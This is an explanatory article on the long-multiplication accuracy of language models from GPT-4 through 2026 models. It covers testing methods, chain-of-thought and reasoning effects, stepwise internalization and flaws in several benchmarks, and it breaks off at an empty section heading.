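# How accurately frontier language models multiply long numbers, from GPT-4 to o1 and later models

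## How multiplication is tested, and how GPT-4 did in 2023 and early 2024

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. Since 2023, researchers have tested how accurately these models calculate by asking them to multiply two long whole numbers without a calculator. Most of the early results are for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Depending on the test, GPT-4 got between 30% and 60% of the products right for two three-digit numbers, about 5% for two four-digit numbers, and none for two five-digit numbers.

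Those scores are now out of date. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) notes that commercial models have since improved at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations. Small models remain weak. Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion parameters, got 26.5% of three-digit products right in the paper's test. Later claims of progress use GPT-4's results as their baseline, so it matters exactly what the testers measured.

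Multiplication suits this kind of testing because the rule is short and fully known, and a one-line program can check any answer. There are also 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so a pair drawn at random will almost always be absent from the model's training data.

Here, n×n multiplication means multiplying one n-digit number by another, so 4×4 stands for two four-digit numbers. The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of problems in which every digit of the answer is right. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) contains a typical near miss, in which GPT-4 answered 12,014,052 for 1394 × 8618 when the correct product is 12,013,492. The answer scores zero even though it is off by only about 0.005% and five of its eight digits are right.

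### The school method and its digit products

Take 347 × 286. The school method multiplies 347 by each digit of 286, starting from the right. For the 6, the steps are 6 × 7 = 42, write 2 and carry 4; then 6 × 4 = 24, plus the carried 4 is 28, write 8 and carry 2; then 6 × 3 = 18, plus the carried 2 is 20. The row reads 2,082. The 8 stands for 80 and gives 27,760 by the same routine, and the 2 stands for 200 and gives 69,400. Adding the rows column by column, again with carries, yields the product:

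2,082 + 27,760 + 69,400 = 99,242

Each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other, which gives nine digit products: 6×7, 6×4, 6×3, 8×7, 8×4, 8×3, 2×7, 2×4 and 2×3. An n×n multiplication has n² digit products, so the count rises by almost 80% from 3×3 to 4×4, which has 16. It reaches 25 for 5×5, 81 for 9×9 and 400 for 20×20. The number of carries and column additions grows too.

The order in which a model writes digits also makes multiplication harder. A person works out 99,242 from the right, but a language model normally writes it from the left. The leading 9 is 2 + 6 plus a carry from the thousands column, so a model that answers at once has to work out that carry before it writes anything. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect with a small transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models) trained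 to multiply a longer number by a single digit. With three attention heads, the components that use information from earlier tokens, it reached 89.8% accuracy when it wrote answers in the normal order and 99.3% when it wrote the last digit first.

### Direct answer, chain of thought and tool use

In a direct answer, the model gives the product without writing out any steps. It has to do all the work inside the network, which has a fixed number of layers, as it produces the digits.

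With a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. It runs through its layers again for each token it writes, and it can use the partial results already in the text. In 2023, testers got these steps by asking for them or by putting worked examples in the prompt. Reasoning models such as o1, which Yuntian Deng tested in September 2024, produce them as a result of their training.

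Tool use means that the model runs code or a calculator. *GPT-4 Equipped with Numeric Calculation* (2023), a Microsoft Research report, proposed adding a step in which GPT-4 generates calculation code, to make up for its weakness with numbers. This is sensible, but the resulting score measures whether the model can copy two numbers correctly into a program, not whether it can multiply them itself.

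*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 got 4.0% of 4×4 problems right when answering directly and 77.0% of the same problems right with a chain of thought. Comparing one model's direct score with another's chain-of-thought score may therefore suggest a large improvement where there is none.

Even within one condition, accuracy depends on how the numbers are written. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports testing GPT-4 on random 3×3 problems, varying only the way the numbers were written. Accuracy was 46% with digits, 39% with lowercase words and 17% with words in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). A program that parsed the numbers and then applied the school method would have scored the same in all three formats.

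### GPT-4 without written steps

The fullest early study was *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), from a team at the Allen Institute for AI. It tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and several other models between January and May 2023, with 500 test examples per task. The multiplication questions had the form "What is 4 times 32?" and went up to five digits per number. When both numbers had three digits (3×3), GPT-4 got 59% right and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell to near zero at the larger sizes, and GPT-4 got 4% right on 4×4, according to a blog summary of the work, also titled *Faith and fate* (Dziri, 2023). Adding solved examples to the prompt, with answers but no steps, barely helped.

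Other groups measured much the same thing with different prompts. Deng and colleagues included five examples and forbade steps ("Do not break the problem down, directly produce the answer"). Qiu and colleagues asked "What's the answer of a*b?" without requesting or forbidding steps. *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses problems from BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, as Deng and colleagues did.

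| GPT-4, exact-match accuracy | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziri and colleagues, with the 4×4 figure from Dziri | 59% | 4% | near 0% |
| *Embers of Autoregression*, numbers in digits | 46% | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 30.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Deng and colleagues, steps forbidden | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 60% | 6% | 0% |

The scores for 3×3 differ by a factor of two, while those for 4×4 agree within two percentage points. GPT-4's accuracy was falling steeply at three digits, so a change of prompt, model version or sampling setting could change the score a lot. At four digits its accuracy was already close to zero, so the same changes could make little difference.

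Qiu and colleagues also tested unequal lengths, with 100 problems for each combination. They set out the results as an accuracy grid, with the digits of one number on each axis, a layout that later tests of longer numbers also use. The table below sorts the same results by the number of digit products:

| Digit products | Problem sizes | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2×2, and every size with a one-digit number | 94% to 100% |
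| 6 | 2×3 and 3×2 | 95% and 91% |
| 8 | 2×4 and 4×2 | 74% and 82% |
| 9 | 3×3 | 60% |
| 10 | 2×5 and 5×2 | 59% and 58% |
| 12 | 3×4 and 4×3 | 25% and 29% |
| 15 | 3×5 and 5×3 | 17% and 13% |
| 16 | 4×4 | 6% |
| 20 | 4×5 and 5×4 | 1% and 0% |
| 25 | 5×5 | 0% |

The number of digit products predicts these scores well. Problem sizes with the same count scored within eight points of each other, and beyond five digit products accuracy fell steadily as the count rose. A 2×5 problem was about as hard as a 3×3 problem, although its longer number has two more digits. If failure means accuracy below half, GPT-4 began to fail between ten and twelve digit products when given a plain question.

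The wrong answers had a pattern too. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 often got the first and last digits right in products that were wrong overall, as in the 1394 × 8618 example. They explained this with a measure called relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is a digit of the answer, X is a set of digits from the question, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A value of 1 means that X fully determines Y, and 0 means that X gives no information about Y. The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, so the value there is 1. The first digits of the two numbers give about 0.79 for the first digit of the product, but their last digits give only about 0.10 for the second-to-last digit of the product. A model can therefore get the digits at either end from shortcuts that use only two digits, so getting them right doesn't show that it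 followed the method, but it needs the full calculation for the middle digits.

Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with MathGLM, a model they had trained. In *Math is hard*, a critique of their claims, Gary Marcus quotes their results for "5 digit multiplication problems" as 85.16% for the largest MathGLM, 5.43% for ChatGPT and 6.64% for GPT-4. That test mixed different arithmetic operations, so none of these is a multiplication score. Their paper also gives GPT-4's score on it as 6.67%, not 6.64%. On five-digit multiplication alone, they report 0.0% for GPT-4 and 89.9% for MathGLM.

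The mixed test also looks small. GPT-4 scored 6.67% at five digits, 10.0% at six, 3.33% at seven, 0% at eleven and 6.90% at twelve, which is consistent with zero to three correct answers out of about thirty at each length. These scores don't establish a trend in GPT-4's accuracy. Marcus's larger point about reliability, that a pocket calculator would score 100% at every length, does not depend on them.

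### What training on multiplication changed

GPT-4's errors may have come from too little multiplication in its training data. Dziri and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4, so they tested this explanation by fine-tuning its predecessor, GPT-3, which means training it further on a chosen task. They used about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers, covering sizes up to 3×3 and 4×2. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in the training set, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. They fine-tuned a second version on worked solutions up to 3×2 that spelled out each digit product and carry. It was also nearly perfect at the trained sizes but failed entirely on larger problems.

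The team then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, because some networks suddenly begin to generalise at that stage (grokking). Two such runs, which cost $50,000 and $40,000, did not improve accuracy on larger sizes. Training on every size up to 5×5 would have cost an estimated $12 million with answers alone and $700 million with worked solutions.

The paper concludes from this that the models match sub-steps they have seen in training and do not learn the general procedure. Its most direct evidence comes from counting how often the whole calculation leading to each intermediate result in a test problem occurred in the training data. Those calculations occurred significantly more often for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong. Pattern matching would produce this correlation, but problems made of common sub-steps may also be easier for other reasons. The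 count also provides little direct evidence about GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI has not published.

Other training experiments from the same months fit the narrower finding that models succeed at the lengths they were trained on. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a far weaker model than GPT-4, on 808,000 problems with written steps and the digits in reverse order. The fine-tuned model scored 100% on 5×5 problems, the length it had trained on. Transformers could evidently carry out long multiplication at a fixed size, but in 2023 nobody had shown one that learned the method on short numbers and then applied it to longer ones.

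### What remained when GPT-4 wrote its steps

GPT-4 multiplied much more accurately when its prompt included worked solutions. In tests by Dziri and colleagues, these raised its accuracy on 3×3 problems from 59% to 92%, though it stayed near zero on the most complex problems. Deng and colleagues did considerably better on larger problems with five examples that multiplied the first number by one digit of the second at a time and kept a running total. Given these examples, GPT-4 scored 77.0% on 4×4 and 44.3% on 5×5. ChatGPT scored 42.8% and 4.5%.

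The two studies disagree about the largest sizes, and neither establishes why. Dziri and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which lets a model sometimes pick a less likely token, and one wrong token in a long calculation can make the product wrong. Deng and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which always picks the most likely token. Their prompt was also more compact, with one line per row of the school method, while Dziri and colleagues' prompt spelled out every digit product and carry. Either difference could explain much of the gap. The 44.3% accuracy on 5×5 is hard to reconcile with the view in *Faith and Fate* that written steps cannot resolve the underlying problem.

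In an informal trial in August 2023, Bob Carpenter tried to teach GPT-4 to multiply the way one might teach a person. He described it in a statistics blog post, *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*. His prompt listed all the one-digit products, then showed how to split numbers into hundreds, tens and ones, multiply each part of one number by each part of the other, and add up the results one at a time. GPT-4 then correctly multiplied 423 × 567 (239,841) and 2357 × 15 (35,355).

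GPT-4 failed when multiplying two four-digit numbers. It split the numbers properly and worked out the intermediate terms, but it could not add the 16 terms together. Carpenter said he had shown only that his own prompt failed. His caution was justified, because the running totals of Deng and colleagues need just three additions for the same problem. A reader who tried to develop a four-digit procedure with GPT-4 commented on the post that it succeeded more often than not, but never reliably.

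Dziri and colleagues looked more systematically at where written solutions break down. They treated each solution as a graph in which every intermediate result is a node, and compared it with the correct graph. A node is fully correct if it and everything leading up to it is right. The other three categories are easiest to see in 347 × 286:

- If the model writes 8 × 7 = 54, it has made a local error, a wrong step from correct inputs.
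- If it then correctly builds the row 27,740 from that 54, the row contains a propagation error, a sound step from a wrong input.
- If it nevertheless ends with 99,242, although its rows add up to 99,222, the last step is a restoration error, a right value from a wrong computation.

GPT-4 with worked examples in the prompt and GPT-3 fine-tuned on worked solutions both got nearly all the early nodes fully correct, but the share of fully correct nodes fell towards zero later in the calculation. Propagation errors, in which a correct step is applied to a value that is already wrong, usually outnumbered local errors.

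The paper also found that 82.3% of the correct final answers to 4×2 problems, a size missing from the training data, came with at least one error in the written steps. It interprets this as a sign of memorised answers. However, it counts any node without a counterpart in the correct graph as wrong, so some of these errors may be departures from the expected layout rather than bad arithmetic.

On 4×4 problems in tests by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 missed 96 out of 100 when it had to answer at once and 23 when it could write out the rows, so most of its trouble came from answering directly. On 5×5 problems, it missed all 100 when answering directly and about 56 when it wrote out its steps. The need to hold carries in the network before writing the first digit can't be the main explanation for those 56 errors. They came from slips in single steps and in the additions, which later steps carried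 through to the answer.

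## Yuntian Deng's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. That month Yuntian Deng, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo, tested them on multiplications of up to 20 digits by 20 digits (20×20). o1 did fairly well up to about 9×9, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main non-reasoning model, struggled from about 4×4. o1 could thus handle a calculation about five times as long as the one that gave GPT-4o trouble, measured by the number of single-digit products (81 against 16).

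### What was new in o1

OpenAI trained o1 to write a chain of thought without being asked, and to make better use of it. OpenAI says in its announcement that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that the model learned this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one isn't working.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* describes o1-preview as an early version of a model still to come, and o1-mini as a faster, cheaper model. OpenAI didn't release the full o1 until December 2024, so "o1" in accounts from that autumn means either o1-preview or o1-mini.

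OpenAI hides most of what these models write before they answer, but it reports the number of reasoning tokens, so a tester can measure how much o1 writes for a multiplication but cannot check the steps. In *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024), o1-preview produced 53,971 tokens on a 19-question mathematics exam, and only 13,139 were visible. GPT-4o produced 16,071 tokens on the same exam.

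### The accuracy grids

Deng presented his results as accuracy grids, a layout used earlier in tests of GPT-4 on problems up to 5×5 digits. Each cell's colour shows the accuracy for one pair of number lengths, and problems with two numbers of equal length lie on the diagonal. Cells that mirror each other across the diagonal, such as 3×12 and 12×3, involve the same digit products, so their scores should be close.

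The shape of the high-accuracy region can also help show what makes a problem hard. If difficulty depends on the number of digit products, as it did for GPT-4, a 5×16 problem (80 digit products) should be about as hard as a 9×9 problem (81), and the region will have a curved edge. If difficulty depends on the length of the longer number, 5×16 should be much harder than 9×9, and the region will look more like a square.

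The results in single cells are less certain. If a model's true accuracy at some size is 80% and the tester tries ten problems, the model will get between six and ten right about 97% of the time, so the cell could show anything from 60% to 100% by luck.

Deng published the grids in posts on X, not in a paper. The only written accounts of the results are the summary in those posts and an interview of 18 October 2024 in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024). In the interview, he says that o1 struggles "especially when multiplying numbers beyond nine digits" and that GPT-4o "struggled even with four-digit multiplication". He doesn't specify what accuracy he means by "struggles", what prompt he used, or how many problems he tested per cell. He also refers only to "o1", without comparing o1-preview and o1-mini.

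The interview doesn't mention tools either, but the results make tool use unlikely. GPT-4o could write and run Python scripts, as a reply in the comments on Understanding AI points out, and Python multiplies whole numbers of any length exactly. A model that ran code should not have failed at ten digits, let alone four.

Writing more steps could explain some of o1's lead over GPT-4o, but not all of it. GPT-4 had multiplied far better with a chain of thought than without one, but it still failed on longer numbers. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) extended the earlier GPT-4 tests to these sizes, again with five worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 44% on 5×5 to 3% on 7×7 and 0% on 9×9, so written steps alone did not get it near the sizes that o1 could handle. The rest of the gain presumably comes from o1's training. Deng notes in the University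 of Waterloo interview that OpenAI has disclosed little about that training.

### When the prompt requires the school method

A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI described a stricter test in the comments on its article about o1. The prompt told the model to multiply two numbers "using the 'grade school' arithmetic algorithm, showing all steps including carries". o1 could usually multiply five-digit numbers this way but not six-digit ones, while GPT-4o could multiply two-digit numbers and sometimes three-digit ones. Both models failed at shorter numbers than in Deng's test, and o1 again did much better than GPT-4o.

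In a later comment, the reader compared these results with an accuracy of 84.6% for o1 on 6×6, a figure that someone else had evidently cited. The comment doesn't name Deng, but the figure fits his results. A score of 84.6% requires at least 13 problems (11 of them right), whereas the reader had tried only "a few examples" at 6×6, and o1 got them all wrong. Bad luck is still a poor explanation for the gap, because if o1's true accuracy was 84.6%, it would get three problems in a row wrong less than once in 250 attempts.

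The reader guessed that naming the method made the task harder, which is plausible. Without that instruction, a model can choose a method that suits the numbers. It might work out 347 × 286 as 347 × 300 − 347 × 14, which is 104,100 − 4,858 = 99,242, and then check the result another way. The instruction rules out such shortcuts and adds a carry to write down at almost every step. The reader may also have used a different o1 model from the one that produced the 84.6%. Still, the length at which o1 began to fail seems to have depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so "about nine digits" applies only to Deng's prompt.

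### Reasoning tokens grew more slowly than the problem

Deng also counted reasoning tokens. Their number reportedly grew less than in proportion to the size of the problem.

It is interesting because the school method gets longer so quickly. Going from 5×5 to 10×10 doubles the digits but quadruples the digit products, from 25 to 100. The worked solutions that Deng, Choi and Shieber used in their own training show what this means in tokens:

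| Problem size | Digit products | Tokens in the written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 16 | 46 |
| 5×5 | 25 | 74 |
| 7×7 | 49 | 148 |
| 9×9 | 81 | 246 |

These counts fit the formula 3n² + n − 6 exactly, which is about three tokens per digit product. A 20×20 problem in the same format would take about 1,200 tokens. (The paper's section on limitations says that the length grows exponentially with the number of digits, but its own counts are quadratic.)

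If o1's chain of thought grew more slowly than this, the model wrote fewer tokens per digit product as the numbers got longer, possibly because it began to skip or merge steps. It would then have had to do several digit products at once inside the network, as when answering directly, which GPT-4 did very badly. That would help explain why o1's accuracy fell on longer numbers.

However, a model could write out every digit product and still use only slightly more tokens for longer numbers. If it always used 1,000 tokens to restate the problem and check the result, plus three tokens per digit product, it would write 1,075 tokens for 5×5 and 1,300 for 10×10, an increase of only 21%. OpenAI's settings could also have affected the token counts. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, noted in September 2024 that OpenAI had fixed how much computation the o1 models use for an answer and had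 hidden the details from developers.

Later work supports the general concern about short chains. *Reasoning about Reasoning* proves that some tasks need a chain of thought at least as long as the input. In its experiments on such tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more as the input grew and made mistakes when forced to think less. They also often used far more tokens than necessary. None of the tasks was multiplication, so finding out what o1 did would still require reading its hidden steps.

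### Stepwise internalization

Deng compared o1 with GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers. He had trained it to multiply without writing any steps, using stepwise internalization, the method that he, Choi and Shieber introduced in May 2024.

The idea is to teach the model the written method first and then take the steps away a little at a time. In the paper's example, 12 × 34, the steps are the two rows 48 and 360, and the answer is 408. All numbers appear with their last digit first, so the model sees 84, 063 and 804. Training then goes through these stages:

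| Stage | Steps the model has to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

Call the question x, the tokens of the written steps z₁ to zₘ, and the answer y. Once the trainers have removed s tokens, training minimises

−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

This is the usual training objective for a language model, applied only to the remaining steps and the answer. After each token is removed, further training pushes the model to compute internally what it used to write down. In the real runs, training removed eight tokens with each pass through the 808,000 training problems, so removing all 246 tokens of a 9×9 solution took about 31 passes.

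The procedure is fragile, because every removal suddenly changes what the model has to do. Two measures helped to stabilise it:

- The trainers reset the optimiser, the program that adjusts the model's parameters, after each removal, because it keeps running statistics that no longer fit the new task.
- About 2% of the time they removed one or more extra tokens, so that the model had already practised a little for the next stage.

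When the trainers left out either measure, accuracy on 7×7 problems fell to zero during training and never fully recovered. Removing 16 tokens per pass also failed, and removing tokens from the end of the steps instead of the beginning worked much worse. Even with eight tokens per pass, one of two 9×9 runs solved the task without any written steps, while the other, which differed only in its random seed, did not.

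The successful runs were very accurate. The paper tested 1,000 new problems at each size:

| GPT-2 Small, exact-match accuracy | 4×4 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to write all steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on direct answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct answers, after distillation | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| Direct answers, after stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

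In a 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues used distillation, training one network to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. This method needed the larger GPT-2 Medium to reach 96% accuracy when multiplying two 5-digit numbers (5×5). Stepwise internalization got GPT-2 Small to 99% on 9×9, and the model answered 11 times as fast as the version that wrote out all its steps.

With two 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could no longer do all the steps internally, but its accuracy stayed above 70% when it wrote some of them out. Two months later, in July 2024, Deng announced on his homepage that a 12-layer GPT-2 trained with the same approach solved 20-digit multiplication with 99.5% accuracy. He also released a public demo, *Predicting Multiplication with GPT-2*. When he tested o1, a tiny model could therefore already multiply the longest numbers in his grids.

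GPT-2's 99% accuracy on 9×9 multiplication does not show that it multiplies better than o1 in general. The paper's experiments used a separate training set for each size, and the 9×9 set contained only nine-digit numbers. The model was not trained to do anything else, and its 99% does not measure its accuracy on 8×8 or 10×10. It also read and wrote digits in reverse, which makes carrying easier. o1 is a general model that had to recognise the task from a request, choose a method and handle every size in the grid, but it could write thousands of tokens before answering, while GPT-2 had to produce the first digit of the answer immediately.

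The small model shows that a transformer can learn to multiply long numbers. It can't have memorised the answers from 808,000 examples, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), by Bai, Pres and colleagues including Deng, examines how a model trained with implicit chain of thought multiplies. According to the University of Chicago's account, the model stores partial products and retrieves them later through a sparse, tree-like pattern of attention. A two-layer model that failed completely under standard training reached 99% accuracy once the researchers added a training signal for the intermediate values. The transformer design therefore does not by itself rule out accurate multiplication of long numbers, and o1's errors beyond nine digits need another explanation.

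## Results for later reasoning models, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in January 2025. Deng reportedly ran his grid of multiplication problems on it soon afterwards and found it much better than o1, but weak past about 13×13 digits. Long multiplication at that size involves 169 single-digit products, about twice the 81 in a 9×9 problem, the size past which o1 struggled.

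*If we don't build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win*, an AI newsletter from February, lists reliable multiplication of 14-digit numbers as the "new frontier" among things language models couldn't do. It doesn't give an accuracy level or the number of problems tested at each size, so the implied 13-digit limit is approximate.

The length at which a reasoning model fails also depends on how much it is allowed to write. *Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic* (Dalton, 2025) tested n×n problems on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with an adjustable cap on reasoning tokens. Accuracy fell abruptly at some length under every cap. Raising the cap tended to move the drop to longer numbers but left the shape of the curve much the same.

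Under a cap of 4,096 tokens, the model's token use rose to about 3,000 as the numbers got longer and then dropped steeply. Raising the cap to 8,192 improved accuracy, even though the model still used fewer than 4,096 tokens. A cap of 4,096 is more than enough for the school method in a compact format, even at 20×20, so the cap alone doesn't explain the failures. Dalton concludes that reasoning models rely on heuristics that fail on long problems. The drop in token use fits that view, but it would also fit a model that has learned the method and stops early.

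### Seven fixed products

S. Anand's informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), covers far more models, 67 by June 2026, but far fewer problems. Every model gets the same seven:

| Problem | Size | Digit products |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 2×2 | 4 |
| 123 × 456 | 3×3 | 9 |
| 1,234 × 5,678 | 4×4 | 16 |
| 12,345 × 6,789 | 5×4 | 20 |
| 123,456 × 789,012 | 6×6 | 36 |
| 1,234,567 × 8,901,234 | 7×7 | 49 |
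| 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 | 9×9 | 81 |

In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models solved six of seven multiplication problems, the most of any model, and missed only the 9×9 problem, which no model solved. OpenAI's best non-reasoning models and DeepSeek V3 solved the first five. Sixteen models, including the latest from Google, Anthropic and Meta, solved four. Reasoning models did not always do better than ordinary ones, as DeepSeek V3 beat DeepSeek R1, the same company's reasoning model.

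In one of the 2025 transcripts, o3-mini got the 7×7 problem, 1,234,567 × 8,901,234, wrong because of a single error. It correctly rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766, but then replaced 98,766 with 100,000 − 234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. Every later step was right, and the answer was too low by exactly 1,234,567 × 1,000, or about 0.01%. With its reasoning effort set to high, o3-mini got this product right.

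Anand updated the test on 15 June 2026, with five attempts at each product and therefore a maximum score of 35:

| Model | Score out of 35 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 Mini | 30 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 10 |

*LLM Mental Math* calls the perfect scores a major improvement over May 2025, when no model solved the 9×9 problem. That comparison is weak because the 2025 answer key was wrong. The correct product is 121,932,631,112,635,269, but JavaScript rounds it to 121,932,631,112,635,260 because its ordinary numbers are exact only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. The test may therefore have marked correct answers as wrong, and six out of seven may have been the highest possible score. Anand fixed the key in 2026 but did not rerun the older models.

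The choice of problems is also a weakness. Most of the numbers have their digits in sequence, which is how people tend to make up examples, so some of the products have probably appeared in training data. The test has also been online since May 2025. Five attempts at one product reveal little about other numbers of the same length, and they are too few to measure accuracy precisely even on that product. A model that got it right 55% of the time would still get all five attempts right about one time in 20.

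The largest problem is also only 9×9 digits, a size that o1 handled fairly well in September 2024. A score of 35 out of 35 suggests that a model reliably gets these seven products right, but it can't show whether the model can multiply longer numbers than o1 could.

### Why GPT-5.4 failed at five digits

Other tests from 2026 seem to contradict these scores. In April, two months before GPT-5.5 got 35 out of 35, *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 almost always failed on 5×5 problems.

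Their benchmark has 10,000 problems, each in the form of text, an image and, where possible, audio. It measures difficulty by arithmetic load:

C = (total digits in both numbers) × (non-zero digits in both numbers)

The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. The load of 4,000 × 3,000 is also 16, or 8 × 2, because only two of its eight digits are nonzero and zeros require less work. An n×n problem without zeros has a load of 4n², four times its number of digit products. That gives 36 for 3×3, 64 for 4×4 and 100 for 5×5.

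For each model, Balter and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the chance of a correct answer from the load:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C))

The chance is 50% where C = −β₀/β₁. GPT-5.4 has β₀ = 11.08 and β₁ = −0.161 for typed digits, so it falls to 50% at a load of about 69, slightly above that of a 4×4 problem. Putting the loads for 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 into the fitted curves gives these predictions:

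| Model, typed digits | Load at 50% accuracy | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 97% | 72% | 8% |

These values come from a smooth curve and are not measured scores. The curve explains 64% of the variation in GPT-5.4's results but only 38% in Qwen3-VL-235B's. Even so, the values are far below o1's 2024 results.

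The likely reason is that these models wrote little or no reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got every problem right up to a load of 100, used at least ten times as many output tokens as any other model. It took more than an hour for each form of input, while the others finished in minutes. The team then extended Gemini's test to a load of 400, equivalent to multiplying two 10-digit numbers without zeros. Gemini's accuracy began to fall at a load of about 360, on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. o1's accuracy began to fall at a similar length, though the paper gives no accuracy figures for Gemini in this range.

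In a separate check, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form, so misreading can't explain the low scores. The form still affected the calculation somewhat. Grok 4.20's 50% point fell from a load of 69.9 with typed digits to 50.8 with number words in an image.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) shows the effect of reasoning more directly, because it compares the same models at different settings. It counts an answer as correct if the first 15 significant digits match, which covers every digit of a 7×7-digit product but not of most longer products.

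| Multiplication accuracy | Maximal reasoning | Minimal or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 63.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 13.6% |

GPT-5 had by far the highest score with maximal reasoning and nearly the lowest without it. Its advantage at multiplication came entirely from the reasoning it wrote before answering. A table that omits the reasoning setting could therefore show GPT-5 at the top or near the bottom.

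Direct answers have improved much less since 2023. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right without reasoning, but even frontier models cannot multiply five-digit numbers this way. It therefore uses 1,000 random four-digit problems, with the instruction "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." The limit for direct answers has thus risen by roughly one digit since GPT-4 was tested in 2023. The fitted curve for GPT-5.4 shows the same limit, with 68% accuracy at 4×4 digits and almost zero at 5×5.

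### Older models and a looser way of scoring

*Beyond Accuracy*, another paper from April 2026, appears to place a limit somewhere between 8 and 15 digits. Patil, Kumar and colleagues tested seven models on multiplying two numbers with 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 15 digits, with 50 problems at each length. The instructions required step-by-step solutions, and the sampling temperature was zero.

The paper reports that "frontier models" stayed above 50% accuracy through eight digits, that the accuracy of smaller models collapsed at four, and that all seven models tested failed at 15. Its appendix identifies the top two as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and lists both at 100% through eight digits and zero at 15. The other five were Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 12B, Ministral 8B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are small, cheap models from 2024, so the result does not describe the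 frontier models of 2026.

Patil and colleagues accepted any answer within 0.5% of the correct product, so the 100% scores are not exact-match accuracy either. GPT-4's wrong answer on 1394 × 8618 was close enough that it would easily have counted as correct. At 8×8 digits, a model could get a dozen digits wrong and still be marked correct.

Because the standard is so loose, the scores of zero at 15 digits are harder to explain than the successes at eight. One of the paper's examples is 492,950,566,229,566 × 177,454,928,531,585. Multiplying 493 by 177 and adding the right number of zeros gives an answer within 0.3% of the product, which is close enough to pass. A model that got every such problem wrong must have made errors in the leading digits or the length of the answer, or failed to finish. Errors in the middle digits, the usual problem with long products, would not have affected the score.

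Patil and colleagues attribute the failure to the 225 single-digit multiplications in a 15×15 problem, which they consider far beyond any model's capacity. But they tested only seven models, too few to support a claim about all models, and o3-mini had reportedly handled problems with 169 such multiplications more than a year earlier. They also tested no lengths between eight and 15 digits, so their results don't show where in that range accuracy drops.

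### Exhaustive tests of small models

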